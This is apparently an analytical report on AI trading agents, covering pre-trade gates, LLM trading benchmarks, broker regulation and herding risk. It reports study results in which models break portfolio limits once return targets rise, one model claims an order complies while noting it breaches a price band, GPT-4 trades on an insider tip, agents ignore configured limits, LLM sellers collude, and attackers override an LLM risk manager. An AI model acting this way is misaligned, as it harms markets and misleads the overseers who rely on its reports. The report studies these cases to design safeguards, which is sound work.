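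It is safer to use only volume that has already traded. Let W be the number of shares that other traders have exchanged since the minute began, and let x be the number the agent has sold in that minute plus the number it still has on offer. The agent's share cannot exceed 10% if:

x / (W + x) ≤ 0.1, which means x ≤ W / 9

After others have traded 4,500 shares, the agent can sell or offer up to 500. Later trades by others can only lower its share of the volume, and late data make W too low, which only makes the limit stricter. However, the agent cannot sell at the start of each minute and has to follow the market's activity instead of anticipating it.

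Orders left over from an earlier minute can also push the agent over the cap. In the example above, 100 shares remained on offer after the first minute. As the paper describes it, the shield compares only the newly proposed quantity with the cap, so it could allow another 1,000 shares in the next minute. If all 1,100 sold while total volume was 10,000, the agent would have taken 11% of the volume. FIA advises firms to count unfilled orders as filled when checking a trader's position limits. Applying the same principle here would reduce the new order to 900 shares.

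### What the test did not exercise

The agent could only sell, so it could not trade with itself, and the shield never had to apply its self-trade rule. The simulated exchanges also blocked any match between two orders from the same trader. The zero in the table is therefore no evidence of how well the shield prevents self-trades.

The paper also proposes that the firm use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets someone verify a statement without seeing the private data behind it. Regulators could then verify that every order followed the rules without seeing the orders. Borjigin and He did not generate any such proofs, although the abstract describes a system that produces them. They checked the trading logs in the ordinary way and passed them to a mock verifier.

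A working proof would show that the firm has a list of orders that follow the rules, but not that the list is complete, so a firm could leave out a forbidden order. Preventing this would require tying the proof to the exchange's own records. Many exchanges already provide a drop copy, a near-real-time report of a firm's trades and order changes, which FIA advises firms to compare with their own records.

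The other problem is deciding which volume data the proof should use. If it used actual volumes, the order for 1,000 shares in a minute with 6,000 trades would fail, even though the shield had approved it. If it used the firm's forecasts, the order would pass, but a regulator would learn only that the firm had obeyed its own forecasts.

### A ledger for an agent that buys and sells

An agent that both buys and sells would need a ledger, a continuously updated record of every order the firm has in the market. Borjigin and He mention such a ledger but did not need to build one. For each order, the ledger should store the exchange, the instrument, whether it is to buy or sell, the price and the quantity that can still trade.

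That quantity can be hard to know, because the firm learns what happened to an order only after a delay. FIX Trading Community's *Order State Changes*, part of the messaging standard that many brokers and exchanges use, gives the example of an order for 10,000 shares. After 2,000 have traded, the firm asks to cancel the rest. Another 3,000 trade before the request arrives, and 1,000 more trade after the other side acknowledges it. When the cancellation takes effect, 6,000 shares have traded, 4,000 of them after the firm asked to cancel. In another example, the whole order fills before it can be canceled, and the firm is told that it is "too late to cancel".

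The standard has a "pending cancel" status for this period and warns in capital letters that the status does not mean the order has been cancelled. Interactive Brokers' *understanding order status message* gives customers a similar warning. A ledger that removed a sell order as soon as the agent asked to cancel it could therefore approve a buy order that traded with the firm's own sell order.

The safe approach is to assume that an order can trade until there is confirmation that it cannot:

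| Latest information | What the ledger should assume can trade |
|---|---|
| Order sent, no reply yet | The full quantity |
| Partly filled | The remainder |
| Cancellation requested | The remainder |
| Change of price or quantity requested | The larger remainder, at whichever price is more likely to trade |
| Filled, cancelled, rejected or expired | Nothing |

If the agent asks to raise an offer from $101 to $103, the ledger should keep it at $101 until the exchange confirms the change. If the agent asks to lower the offer from $103 to $101, the ledger should use $101 immediately.

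With this information, the shield can rule out a self-trade by checking that a buy order's highest price is below every price at which the firm may be selling in the same order book. If the firm has an offer at $101 and the agent wants to buy at up to $102, the shield can lower the limit to $100.99, the highest safe price if prices move in cents. The agent can still buy from anyone selling for less than $101. A market order has no price limit, so the shield would have to add one. Unlike a rule that holds back every opposing order, this check lets a market maker keep a bid at $100 and an offer at $101 in the book at the same time.

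To buy at $101, the agent must first cancel its own offer and wait for confirmation. With the delays in Borjigin and He's simulation, this takes at least 100 milliseconds normally and one second in the slow test. The price may move during the wait, a drawback of compliance that their sell-only agent never faced.

If several programs share the ledger, it must check and record each order in a single step. Otherwise one program could check a purchase at $101 while another checked a sale at $101. Neither order would be in the ledger yet, so both would pass. The ledger must also include stop orders, which wait at the exchange until the price reaches a set level. CME Group notes that a stop order can cause a self-match when it is triggered. The firm sends no message at that moment, so a check on outgoing messages could not prevent the match then.

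Some orders, such as those placed by telephone, will reach the market without passing through the program. Comparing the ledger with the exchange's drop copy would reveal these orders, and the shield could hold back new orders in that instrument until the two records agreed. The exchange's own self-trade prevention is a useful backup, but it can have gaps. According to TSX's *Order Types and Functionality Guide*, the function on its Canadian stock market applies only to the part of an order that is in standard trading units, so any remainder smaller than a standard unit is not protected.

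The ledger must also identify which orders can match. In Borjigin and He's simulation, each exchange has its own order book, so orders on different exchanges cannot trade with each other. But they give the example of an agent that has an offer to sell at $100 on one exchange and then sends an order to buy at $101 on another, and they believe the two would trade. The agent might buy from one trader at $101 and sell to another at $100, which would lose money but would not be a self-trade.

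In real stock markets, whether a firm's orders on two exchanges can trade with each other depends on routing. A broker or exchange may forward a buy order to the exchange with the better price, where it could trade against the firm's own sell order. A ledger should therefore treat two exchanges as one market if an order can be forwarded between them, and as separate markets if the agent has instructed the exchange not to forward it. Always treating them as one would be simpler, but it would block some legitimate trades. For example, an arbitrage program that uses market orders to buy on the cheaper exchange and sell on the more expensive one would appear to be about to trade with itself.

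## Language models as traders: accidental self-trades and the cost of blocking them

Borjigin and He's experiment left open whether a shield stops self-trades. Nandi and colleagues tested this in TradeGauntlet, a simulated order book, with two large language models (LLMs) as the traders. An LLM writes text in response to a prompt, so a developer can state a rule in plain words instead of encoding it in a reward. They compared this kind of instruction with a pre-trade gate that rejects forbidden orders.

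### Two lawful tasks

The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its own open orders, its fills and the reasons for any rejected orders, and replied with new orders in a fixed format. If the program could not read the reply, it placed no orders that minute. The model's task was to buy 40 lots cheaply in half the sessions and, in the rest, to act as a market maker, quoting both bids and offers without owning or owing more than 30 lots.

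Some prompts contained only the task, and others added a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Some sessions had no gate. In the rest, a gate rejected any order that would trade with one of the model's own orders, exceed twice the usual quantity at the best price, or put the model's orders at a third price on the same side of the book. A stricter version, the aggregate gate, also capped the total size of the model's orders on each side.

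Nandi and colleagues ran 1,440 sessions with Haiku and 240 with Sonnet, in scenarios where liquidity dried up, a trend reversed or the price jumped. The whole study cost $18.60, so a firm could afford to repeat such a test whenever it changed a model or a prompt.

The simulator raised a conduct alert when it detected a self-trade or any of three suspicious order patterns. Every alert in the study was for a self-trade during market making. The buying task could hardly have produced an alert, because all four rules depend on activity on both sides of the book. The table shows the market-making results without a gate and with the aggregate gate. Two-sided fills are the number of lots bought or the number sold, whichever is smaller.

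| Model | Prompt | Gate | Sessions with a self-trade | Average two-sided fills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet | Task only | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet | With reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet | With reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku | Task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku | Task only | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
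| Haiku | With reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku | With reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

### How a market maker trades with itself

Suppose a model is bidding 99 and offering ten lots at 101, the lowest offer in the book. A minute later it raises its estimate of the asset's value and changes its quotes to a bid of 101 and an offer of 103. If it sends the new bid before cancelling the old offer, it buys from itself at 101. Cancelling the old offer first avoids this. A market order can cause the same accident when a model that has bought too much sells at the best bid and that bid is its own.

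Sonnet received a list of its open orders every minute, so it had the information to avoid trading with itself. It still made at least ten self-trades in its 30 sessions without a gate or a reminder, which total six hours, or roughly one day on a US stock exchange. A firm that saw ten a day in its logs could find it hard to persuade CME Group that they were incidental. However, the scenarios were turbulent, so the rate might be lower on an ordinary day.

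Haiku, the weaker trader, rarely traded with itself. It also traded less overall, but that explains little of the difference. When the prompt contained only the task, Sonnet had about 12 times as many sessions with a self-trade per lot traded as Haiku did. A likelier reason is that Sonnet quoted at several prices at once, which left more of its own orders that it could trade against.

The reminder cut Sonnet's self-trading sessions from ten to two. Nandi and colleagues estimate the reduction at 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 20). Their estimate is well below the 27-point drop in the table because half of their comparisons are between gated sessions, which had no self-trades to remove.

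The reminder had no detectable benefit for Haiku and reduced its two-sided fills by 2.8 lots, about a fifth. Across all gate settings, 45 of Haiku's 360 market-making sessions with the reminder contained at least one unreadable reply, compared with four of 360 without it. The comparisons leave these sessions out, which may bias the results. In live trading, the model would miss a decision whenever its reply was unreadable, and its old quotes would stay in the market.

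### What the gate cost Sonnet

The aggregate gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by an average of 3.2 lots, or about 15%. The reduction was 21% without the reminder and 8% with it.

If the volume measure includes self-traded lots, some of the lost volume was worthless, and the gate improved the market by removing it. Five self-traded lots in each of the ten affected sessions would account for 1.7 of the 4.8 lots that Sonnet lost without the reminder.

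The gate rejected most orders for reasons other than self-trading. Of the 89 Sonnet orders it rejected, 63 broke the limit on price levels, 16 would have traded with Sonnet's own orders, and 9 exceeded the cap on total size. A gate that checked only for self-trades would have removed the same alerts, probably at a much lower cost, but the study did not include one.

After the gate rejected a forbidden order, Sonnet had to wait a minute, one-twelfth of the session, before it could send a corrected quote. A shield that corrected the price instead would have kept the quote in the market.

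Short sessions can understate how much trading volume a gate removes. TradeGauntlet's gates can also block new orders from an account that has cancelled too large a share of its recent ones. In a separate test, a scripted market maker with large quotes lost 14% of its volume to the aggregate gate over 12 minutes and 75% over an hour, because the block kept recurring. Sonnet's 15% may therefore not hold for a full trading day.

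### When zero alerts are guaranteed

With either gate, the detector found no self-trades by either model, because the gate rejects every order that would cause one. This result shows that the gate worked, but it is not evidence that the models had become more careful.

Nandi and colleagues prove a similar result for another of their rules, the aggregate gate. It accepts a new order only if the account's orders on that side of the book would then total at most twice the usual depth, which is the typical quantity other traders have at the best price. The detector raises an alert only if a group of orders on one side totals at least three times that depth.

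When the gate accepts the last order in such a group, the total is at most twice the depth. The total can't rise after that, because no order can grow, and fills and cancellations only reduce it. It therefore never reaches three times the depth, the level at which the detector raises an alert. With a depth of 10 lots, for example, the gate allows at most 20, and the detector raises an alert only at 30. Changes in depth can't cause an alert either, because the detector uses the largest depth recorded for any order in the group.

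The same argument applies whenever the gate's limit is below the detector's threshold. In a check with one scripted trader, the detector flagged all 40 sessions without the aggregate gate and none of the 40 with it, though the trader ran the same script in both. A firm that sees fewer alerts after tightening its gate therefore can't conclude that its agent has changed.

Rejected orders are better evidence of how an agent would behave if the gate failed. In 60 sessions with the gate, it stopped 16 orders from Sonnet that would have caused self-trades. Without the gate, 12 of 60 sessions contained a self-trade, so Sonnet apparently kept making the mistake when the gate was on. A firm can check for this by running the detector on all the orders the agent tried to send, including those the gate rejected.

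### False alerts on an honest market maker

Fixed conduct rules can miss harmful order patterns, so Nandi and colleagues also trained a statistical detector on seven measures of how an account places, cancels and fills its orders. They set its threshold to allow false alerts in at most 5% of the legitimate training sessions. In new sessions, it wrongly flagged 15 of the large market maker's 100 sessions and none of the 400 sessions from four other legitimate scripts.

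Over all 500 sessions, the false-alert rate was 3%, well within the target. But every false alert was for the same trader, which replaces its quotes often, as market makers do. A compliance team that checked only the average could miss that its detector was making it nearly impossible to serve such customers.

The fixed rules flagged none of these 500 sessions, but they raised false alerts in 34 of 40 sessions with another legitimate market maker, which replaced its quotes every three minutes.

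### Orders that cite a rule and break it

A second test, *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), centers on counting the orders that an agent attempts. It gave LLMs $100,000 in a simulated account and 30 trading decisions over ten days. The rules varied between sessions and included a ban on selling shares on the day of purchase and a ban on trading at a price more than 10% from the previous close. To test the price rule, the simulation raised the price by about 15% on the fourth day and lowered it by about 15% on the seventh. The program recorded each order and the model's explanation before deciding whether to execute it.

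In one case, a version of DeepSeek tried to sell 900 shares at a price that had risen 15.4%, in a market with the 10% limit. The model wrote that the rise was "far exceeding the 10% daily band", yet claimed that its order complied with every rule. The program rejected the order. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) reports a related problem, in which meaningless feedback made an agent sound more aware of risk.

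In the main results, the program rejected 8.9% of orders from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Anthropic's Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. These averages count a session without orders as having no rejections, which lowers the average for a model that often does not trade. Astra placed no orders in 42.5% of its sessions, compared with 10.7% for Claude Fable. The table gives rates only for sessions with at least one order. In the last two columns, the prompt told the model either to maximise returns within all the rules or to pursue only profit and "push every boundary".

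| Model | Rejected, all sessions | Rejected, sessions with orders | Told to stay within the rules | Told to pursue only profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 15.5% | 13.8% | 19.4% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 12.9% | 10.6% | 13.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 22.8% | 23.8% | 24.7% |

On this measure Claude Fable did better than Astra, and telling the models to obey the rules had only a modest effect. Some of the apparent benefit of cautious prompts comes from the models trading less. When the prompt told Astra to be conservative, its rejection rate fell from 14.6% to 3.2%, but it placed no orders in 85% of sessions. In the sessions where it did trade, the program rejected about 21% of its orders. The prompts ran on different price paths, so these comparisons are only descriptive.

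Some orders were rejected because the account lacked the cash or the shares, not because they breached market rules. The standard prompt also left out a few details that the program checked, but adding them did not noticeably lower the rejection rate for Astra or Claude Fable. ReguSim has no order book and fills every accepted order in full, so it cannot produce the self-trades that Sonnet made.

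The same models were mediocre at spotting misconduct by others. Luo and colleagues asked them to judge 900 marked orders, half of them part of a simulated manipulation. They scored the answers with F1, which is high only when a detector finds most of the bad orders and raises few false alerts. For wash trades, the LLMs scored 67% to 73%, compared with 76% for a simple set of fixed rules and 81% for a logistic regression. The regression had the advantage of training on 900 labelled examples from the same generator, while the LLMs had seen none.

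### Rules broken without being asked

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tests whether models break rules because someone asks them to or because the rules get in the way of their task. Its benchmark has 828 cases, including some on portfolio management and market making. The eight models tested are older than those in ReguSim.

The difference was clearest for a limit on how much of a portfolio an agent could put into one asset. When the user asked the agent to exceed the limit, none of the eight models did. When the agent had a return target and nobody mentioned breaking the limit, two models exceeded it in 92% and 94% of their trades, and two more did so in over 30%. These rates exclude cases where the model did not trade.

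In a longer version, the agents made decisions over 30 periods, and the return target rose after every ten. All eight models stayed within the limit during the first ten periods. Once no permitted trade could reach the target, the average violation rate jumped to 87.5%. The rate stayed at zero in matched runs where the target did not rise. A compliance team watching for a gradual increase in violations would have had no warning.

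Nandi and colleagues saw something similar on a smaller scale. Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds when they asked it to design orders that would evade surveillance. But when its prompt contained only the market-making task, it traded with itself in a third of its ungated sessions. A test that only asks a model to do something illegal can therefore miss the violations a firm is most likely to see.

### Instructions compared with gates

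In an older experiment, GPT-4 played a trader under pressure to perform and received an inside tip, which it used in most runs. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that the strongest instruction against illegal trading brought the rate close to zero but did not eliminate it. According to *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), prompts that framed the task, from permissive to strongly discouraging, also substantially changed how often the model made the trade. A developer who relies on an instruction therefore also relies on the rest of the prompt.

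An attacker may add text of their own. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) proposes that the model should only suggest a trade, while ordinary software checks who is asking, what the agent may do and whether the necessary people have approved. Ren and colleagues report that, in a test, an agent without rules accepted all 36 unauthorised actions, and one with rules in its prompt accepted 20. The separate software accepted none and still allowed all eight legitimate trades. Because the software is designed to reject unauthorised actions, its perfect record on them is largely expected, and the prompt's 20 failures and the eight legitimate trades are more informative.

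*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) studied two groups of working trading agents built by the researchers' own laboratory. The developers of one group tried to make its agents more careful by having them calculate how far the price could move before the exchange closed their position at a loss. The agents did this in 45% of decisions to open a position, but took positions of the same size anyway. Forced closures were more common after the calculation (5.8%) than without it (1.2%). The calculation need not have caused the difference, because agents may have made it mainly before aggressive trades.

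The two groups also had the same setting for how often an agent should trade. In one group, the setting limited agents even when their owners' written instructions called for more trading. In the other, agents often followed the written instructions and ignored the setting. A user who moves a slider will probably expect a firm limit, but the limit is firm only if software outside the model enforces it.

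A gate is therefore the better safeguard for self-trades, size limits and price limits. *LiveOption* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for options, where one badly chosen position can lose more than the whole account, and recommends hard limits on the maximum loss per trade. The gate should not be another LLM. Ren and colleagues describe a study of trading teams of LLMs where attackers reversed the risk manager's decision on more than 95% of the days when an attack was possible. *Agentic Trading* (2026) points out that even using an LLM to turn a written policy into code makes the gate less predictable. A person should therefore review that code before the firm uses it.

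Instructions can still reduce the trading volume lost to a gate. Sonnet lost less with the reminder, presumably because it sent fewer orders that the gate had to reject. But once the gate was in place, the reminder raised Sonnet's fills only from 18.1 to 18.7 lots and lowered Haiku's from 14.0 to 10.5, so a firm would have to test the reminder separately on each model.

Specific instructions may work better than general ones. Luo and colleagues asked models to review another agent's orders and decide whether the rules allowed them. Of 128 forbidden orders that a program had rejected, Claude Fable wrongly approved eight when it saw only the order, the account and the rules, and 19 when it also saw the trader's explanation. It approved only two when the prompt told it to check the cash, holdings, price limit and other fields one by one. The other models showed no clear improvement with this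 prompt.

Instructions matter most for conduct that a gate cannot detect from an agent's own orders, such as collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) put LLMs in a simulated market as sellers. They colluded much more when they could message each other, and still more when an authority figure pressured them. Regulatory oversight reduced collusion.

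## What brokers must check when customers let AI agents trade

A trading firm that uses a language model can put its own gate between the model and the market. A retail customer who connects a model to a brokerage account usually can't, so the broker has to provide the gate. US and EU rules already require brokers to check orders, and most of these checks apply whether a person or a model chose the order. The rules on testing fit this arrangement less well, because they were written for firms that control the algorithms they must test.

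### Duties before and after a trade

In the US, the main duty comes from SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which dates from 2010. It applies to a broker that can send orders to an exchange or to a private trading venue, whether the orders are its own or a customer's. Before an order leaves the broker, its systems must reject the order if:

- it would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit;
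- its price or size is outside set limits, or it looks like a duplicate;
- it breaks a legal requirement that applies before an order is entered, or the customer may not trade that security;
- it comes from a person or account that the broker has not authorised.

The broker's surveillance staff must receive a report immediately after each trade. The broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

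The rule covers self-trades, wash trades and manipulation without naming them, through a general duty to comply with all the regulations that apply to market access. Whether a trade is a wash trade usually depends on its purpose, so a broker can seldom identify one from a single order and does most of this checking after the trade. FINRA's Rule 5210 does name self-trades, but it sets a duty to prevent patterns of them from the same or related algorithms, which fits a trading firm better than a retail customer with two accounts.

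A broker must keep its market access controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It can assign some of the regulatory checks by contract to a customer that is a registered broker, but not to an ordinary customer or to the company that built the customer's AI agent.

The rule has a gap for retail orders. Brokers send many of these orders to a wholesale trading firm that fills them itself, so they never reach an exchange. If the wholesaler forwards an order to an exchange, the rule applies to the wholesaler, which may not know whose order it is. Under FINRA's rules, the customer's broker still has a general duty to supervise its business.

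Two FINRA notices explain what supervision involves. Regulatory Notice 15-09 (2015) recommends practices for firms that use trading algorithms, including risk assessment, controlled software development, testing before use and contact between developers and compliance staff. Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) reminds firms that FINRA's rules apply to generative AI as to any other technology, including tools from an outside vendor. Neither notice creates new legal requirements, and both concern technology that the firm itself uses. It is unclear whether a broker "uses" an agent that its customer chose and connected.

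### The EU's rules on testing and surveillance

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, is more detailed. It applies to investment firms that engage in algorithmic trading.

| Article | When it applies | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Before using or substantially updating an algorithm | Test that it does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and have a designated person approve it |
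| 7 | During testing | Keep the test environment separate from live trading |
| 15 | Before each order | Apply limits on price, value, volume and number of messages |
| 16 | During trading | Watch for signs of disorderly trading in real time |
| 12 | In an emergency | Cancel any or all unfilled orders immediately |
| 13 | During and after trading | Run automated surveillance for market manipulation, including by clients |

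Of these articles, only Article 13 is aimed at market abuse. It relies on the Market Abuse Regulation's definition of manipulation, so it covers wash trades indirectly. The surveillance system must produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that next day if part of the work is manual. An agent could therefore trade with itself for a full day before anyone had to notice.

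Article 15 offers some faster protection by requiring firms to limit how many times a strategy can repeat an execution automatically. Once a strategy reaches the limit, the system must switch it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This would stop an agent stuck in a loop, whether or not its orders were manipulative.

RTS 6 also has rules for brokers that give clients direct electronic access to a market. These brokers must vet each client and apply their own pre-trade limits and surveillance to the client's orders. But EU law counts a client as having direct access only if the client can control the exact fraction of a second at which an order enters the market. Most customers of an online broker cannot do this, even with an agent.

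### What Robinhood lets an agent do

Robinhood, a US retail broker, opened its accounts to customers' AI agents in May 2026. According to its launch statement (Robinhood, 2026), the agent has a separate account and can trade only with the money the customer puts there. Customers receive a notification of each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. Besides disconnecting an agent, the kill switch in Article 12 must cancel orders already waiting in the market.

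Agents connect to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems use outside services. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives instructions for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and others, and any platform that supports MCP can connect. The agent can read the positions, balances and transactions in all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can place orders only in its own account.

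Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools that an agent can call. One simulates a stock order and returns warnings, another places the order, and a third cancels open orders. An agent could miss the warnings by skipping the simulation, unless Robinhood requires it before each order. Byrd's agent spoofed by placing and cancelling orders, which these tools also allow, but a typical retail account is probably too small to move the price of a heavily traded stock.

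At launch, agents could only buy stocks and sell those they held, so a customer who had not borrowed could lose no more than the account contained. Agents could trade options soon after, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Robinhood warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment, so a separate account limits a customer's losses less when an agent uses them.

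Robinhood's more recent *Put institutional power to work* describes trade approvals that are on by default, so the customer reviews each order before the agent places it. A customer can also tell an agent to trade without asking. Approvals give more protection if Robinhood's servers hold each order until the customer agrees than if the agent is only instructed to ask, because a language model may fail to follow instructions. Even when the servers hold the orders, the customer sees them one at a time, and may approve 30 that look reasonable without noticing that together they form a suspicious pattern.

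Robinhood states that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents" and that customers assume all risk for the agents' orders. Yet its launch statement promises that if a trade looks wrong, support staff can review what the customer asked the agent to do and what the agent did. For an outside agent, Robinhood would presumably need to get the original request from the customer or the AI company, since its systems receive only the resulting tool calls.

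The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July. That was about 0.25% of Robinhood's 27.7 million customers. Finder lists similar products from the brokers Public and SoFi and the crypto exchange Coinbase, all introduced between March and June.

### What a disclaimer can change

In June 2026 seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, 13 questions about these products (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether a customer's choice of an outside agent changes or removes any of the broker's duties, including supervision and order handling. They also asked whether the SEC had approved any of the products or required limits on positions and order sizes, and when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser.

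The lawmakers wanted answers by July 31. As of early December, the SEC does not appear to have published a reply.

Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with the act or its rules. Robinhood's terms may decide whether the customer or the broker bears the loss from a bad trade, but they cannot remove the broker's duties under the market access rule. The broker must still monitor an agent's orders, even if it declines to monitor the agent itself.

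The disclaimer is also harder to apply to agents that the broker supplies. Robinhood now advertises agents inside its own app, where the customer chooses a model and the agent "comes ready" to scan the market and trade. If Robinhood selects the models and provides their tools, the arrangement looks much more like a firm's own use of AI, which FINRA's 2024 notice covers.

The SEC might prefer to apply its existing rules rather than write new ones. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins warned that the agency can suffocate innovation when it treats novelty as "inherently suspect". He was speaking about innovation generally, so the remark is only a hint about how the SEC would treat trading agents.

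### The argument that existing duties are enough

Brokers have never tested how their human customers make decisions. A customer can buy a stock on a hunch, change strategy overnight or follow a stranger's advice, and the broker still applies the same limits. Some brokers have also accepted orders from customers' own programs for years. On this view, an AI agent is one more unreliable source of orders, and the market access rule already handles such sources by checking the orders they produce.

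The argument works well for rules that apply to a single order. A gate that rejects any order above $10,000 works just as well after a change of model. So does a self-trade check, which a broker is in a better position to run than its customer. Suppose a customer has an offer to sell a stock at $20 in an ordinary account, and the agent tries to buy the same stock at $20 in its own account. Robinhood allows up to ten individual accounts per customer and knows who owns them, so it could stop the agent's order before it reached the market.

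The broker could use the same records to warn the customer when an agent's purchase would turn a recent sale into a wash sale. The agent can see that sale too, but it may not check.

These checks fail when a customer uses two brokers. If one agent sells through Robinhood and another buys through Public, each broker sees only one ordinary order. The same is true when customers trade without agents, so this is not a reason for special rules on agents.

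### The argument that they are not

The opposing argument is that nobody has a duty to test a customer's agent. If a European trading firm used the same agent for its own trading, it would have to test and approve the agent, and do so again after any substantial update. A retail customer has no such duty, the AI developer may not be registered with any financial regulator, and the broker disclaims responsibility for the agent's output.

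Updates make the problem worse because the broker may not know about them. A customer can rewrite the prompt, or the AI company can replace the model behind the same product name. The broker then receives different orders from the same account and login, with no explanation.

Such changes can greatly affect an agent's behavior. In the market-making test by Nandi and colleagues, a customer who switched from Claude Haiku to the more capable Claude Sonnet would have raised the share of sessions with a self-trade from under 2% to 33%. In the tests by Ling and colleagues, a higher return target alone made models break a limit they had obeyed.

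A broker could have an agent pass a test in a simulated account before it trades. Such tests cost little to run, but the result would apply only to the model and prompt tested. The broker could require AI platforms to report model changes, but it would have to trust their reports, and customers may be unwilling to share every change to their prompts.

Treating every agent as untested would be more practical. The broker could start each one with low limits on order size and orders per day, then raise them as the agent builds a record. If the agent suddenly began to cancel far more orders or trade much more often, the broker could restore the starting limits until the customer confirmed that the change was deliberate. The broker needs no knowledge of the model to do this, and the separate account makes it easier by keeping the agent's orders apart from the customer's own.

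Existing rules allow a broker to do all this, but they do not clearly require it. The market access rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed", and nobody yet knows what the SEC would consider reasonable for an agent that can change without notice. The existing duties therefore seem adequate for limits that a gate can enforce, but the duty to test needs either a new rule or clear guidance on who must do the testing.

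### When many agents act together

If thousands of customers use the same model, an update could change all their agents' strategies on the same day, whereas human customers change theirs at different times. Suppose 2% of the 70,000 Robinhood accounts react to a news story by each selling $2,000 of a small company's stock, which normally trades $10 million a day. Together they sell $2.8 million, or 28% of a normal day's trading. Every order is small and comes from a different owner, so it passes the size limits and is neither a wash trade nor a self-trade. The credit limits don't stop these orders either, because the customers are selling shares they own.

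Foster and Sherman asked the SEC whether it had studied this kind of herding. In April 2026, the Bank of England told lawmakers that it was testing how AI agents might affect trading, with a focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In Project Logos, the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements put AI portfolio managers in simulated markets.

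Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in his November 2026 speech "Principals and Agents" (Bank of England, *Speeches*) that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A broker might not see any of these outcomes in its own records.

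Hall had raised similar concerns in a 2024 speech about "deep trading agents". According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall also said that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong. That principle works at a bank, where the head of trading can turn the system off. A retail customer's agent has no head of trading, and 1,400 customers whose agents sell at once have no common manager.

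The committee's own assessment later in November also found that harm could arise even if each agent worked as intended. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee identified unresolved questions about accountability, liability and compensation when automated transactions go wrong. Financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Robinhood's separate accounts help show whom the system represented, but an account number does not identify the model.

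Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, was more direct about the limits of current rules, saying in June that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents." She added that human approval of every action was unlikely to be realistic (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). This is a problem for Robinhood's default approvals, especially as the company plans to let agents trade continuously.

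In October, CFTC chairman Michael Selig discussed the agency's own use of AI (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). A regulator that can compare orders across brokers could detect herding, or a customer trading through two firms, more easily than any single broker could. But it would detect them after the trades, when the price might already have fallen.

### Agents at institutions

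Large firms are moving more slowly than retail brokers. Traders interviewed in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to protect their jobs for a while. They have an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the Bank's evidence also suggests that firms are cautious. In October 2025, Hall told lawmakers that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). A year later, the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited.

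In October 2026, the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey that covered how much autonomy financial firms give AI agents. Among firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. Some 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, but only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services in general, so the figures for trading alone could be quite different.

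The existing rules are better suited to firms that deploy their own agents, because these firms can test an agent, record changes to it and name the person who approved it. But a firm may still rent the underlying model from an AI company that updates it. A firm subject to Article 5 would then need a contract that fixes the model version, or at least gives the firm enough warning to test a new version before the agent trades with it.

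## What random, high-dimensional market data do to compliance guarantees

A broker that tests a customer's agent, or a firm that trains its own agent to stay under a violation limit, has to decide how far to trust the result. This is difficult because market data are random, so an agent that behaved well yesterday may break a rule when it meets different prices tomorrow. The data are also high-dimensional, meaning that describing the market at any moment takes many numbers, so a test can cover only a tiny share of the possible situations.

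### Average, probable and certain compliance

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) that Borjigin and He adopted limits only the average number of violations. If the limit is 0.01 violations a day, an agent within that limit can still break the rule an average of 2.5 times in a 250-day trading year.

The average also doesn't show how violations cluster. Suppose agent A has a 1% chance of one violation each day, independently of other days. Its chance of a clean year of 250 trading days is 0.99^250, or about 8%. Agent B has a 99% chance of a clean year and a 1% chance of a year with 250 violations. Both average 2.5 violations a year.

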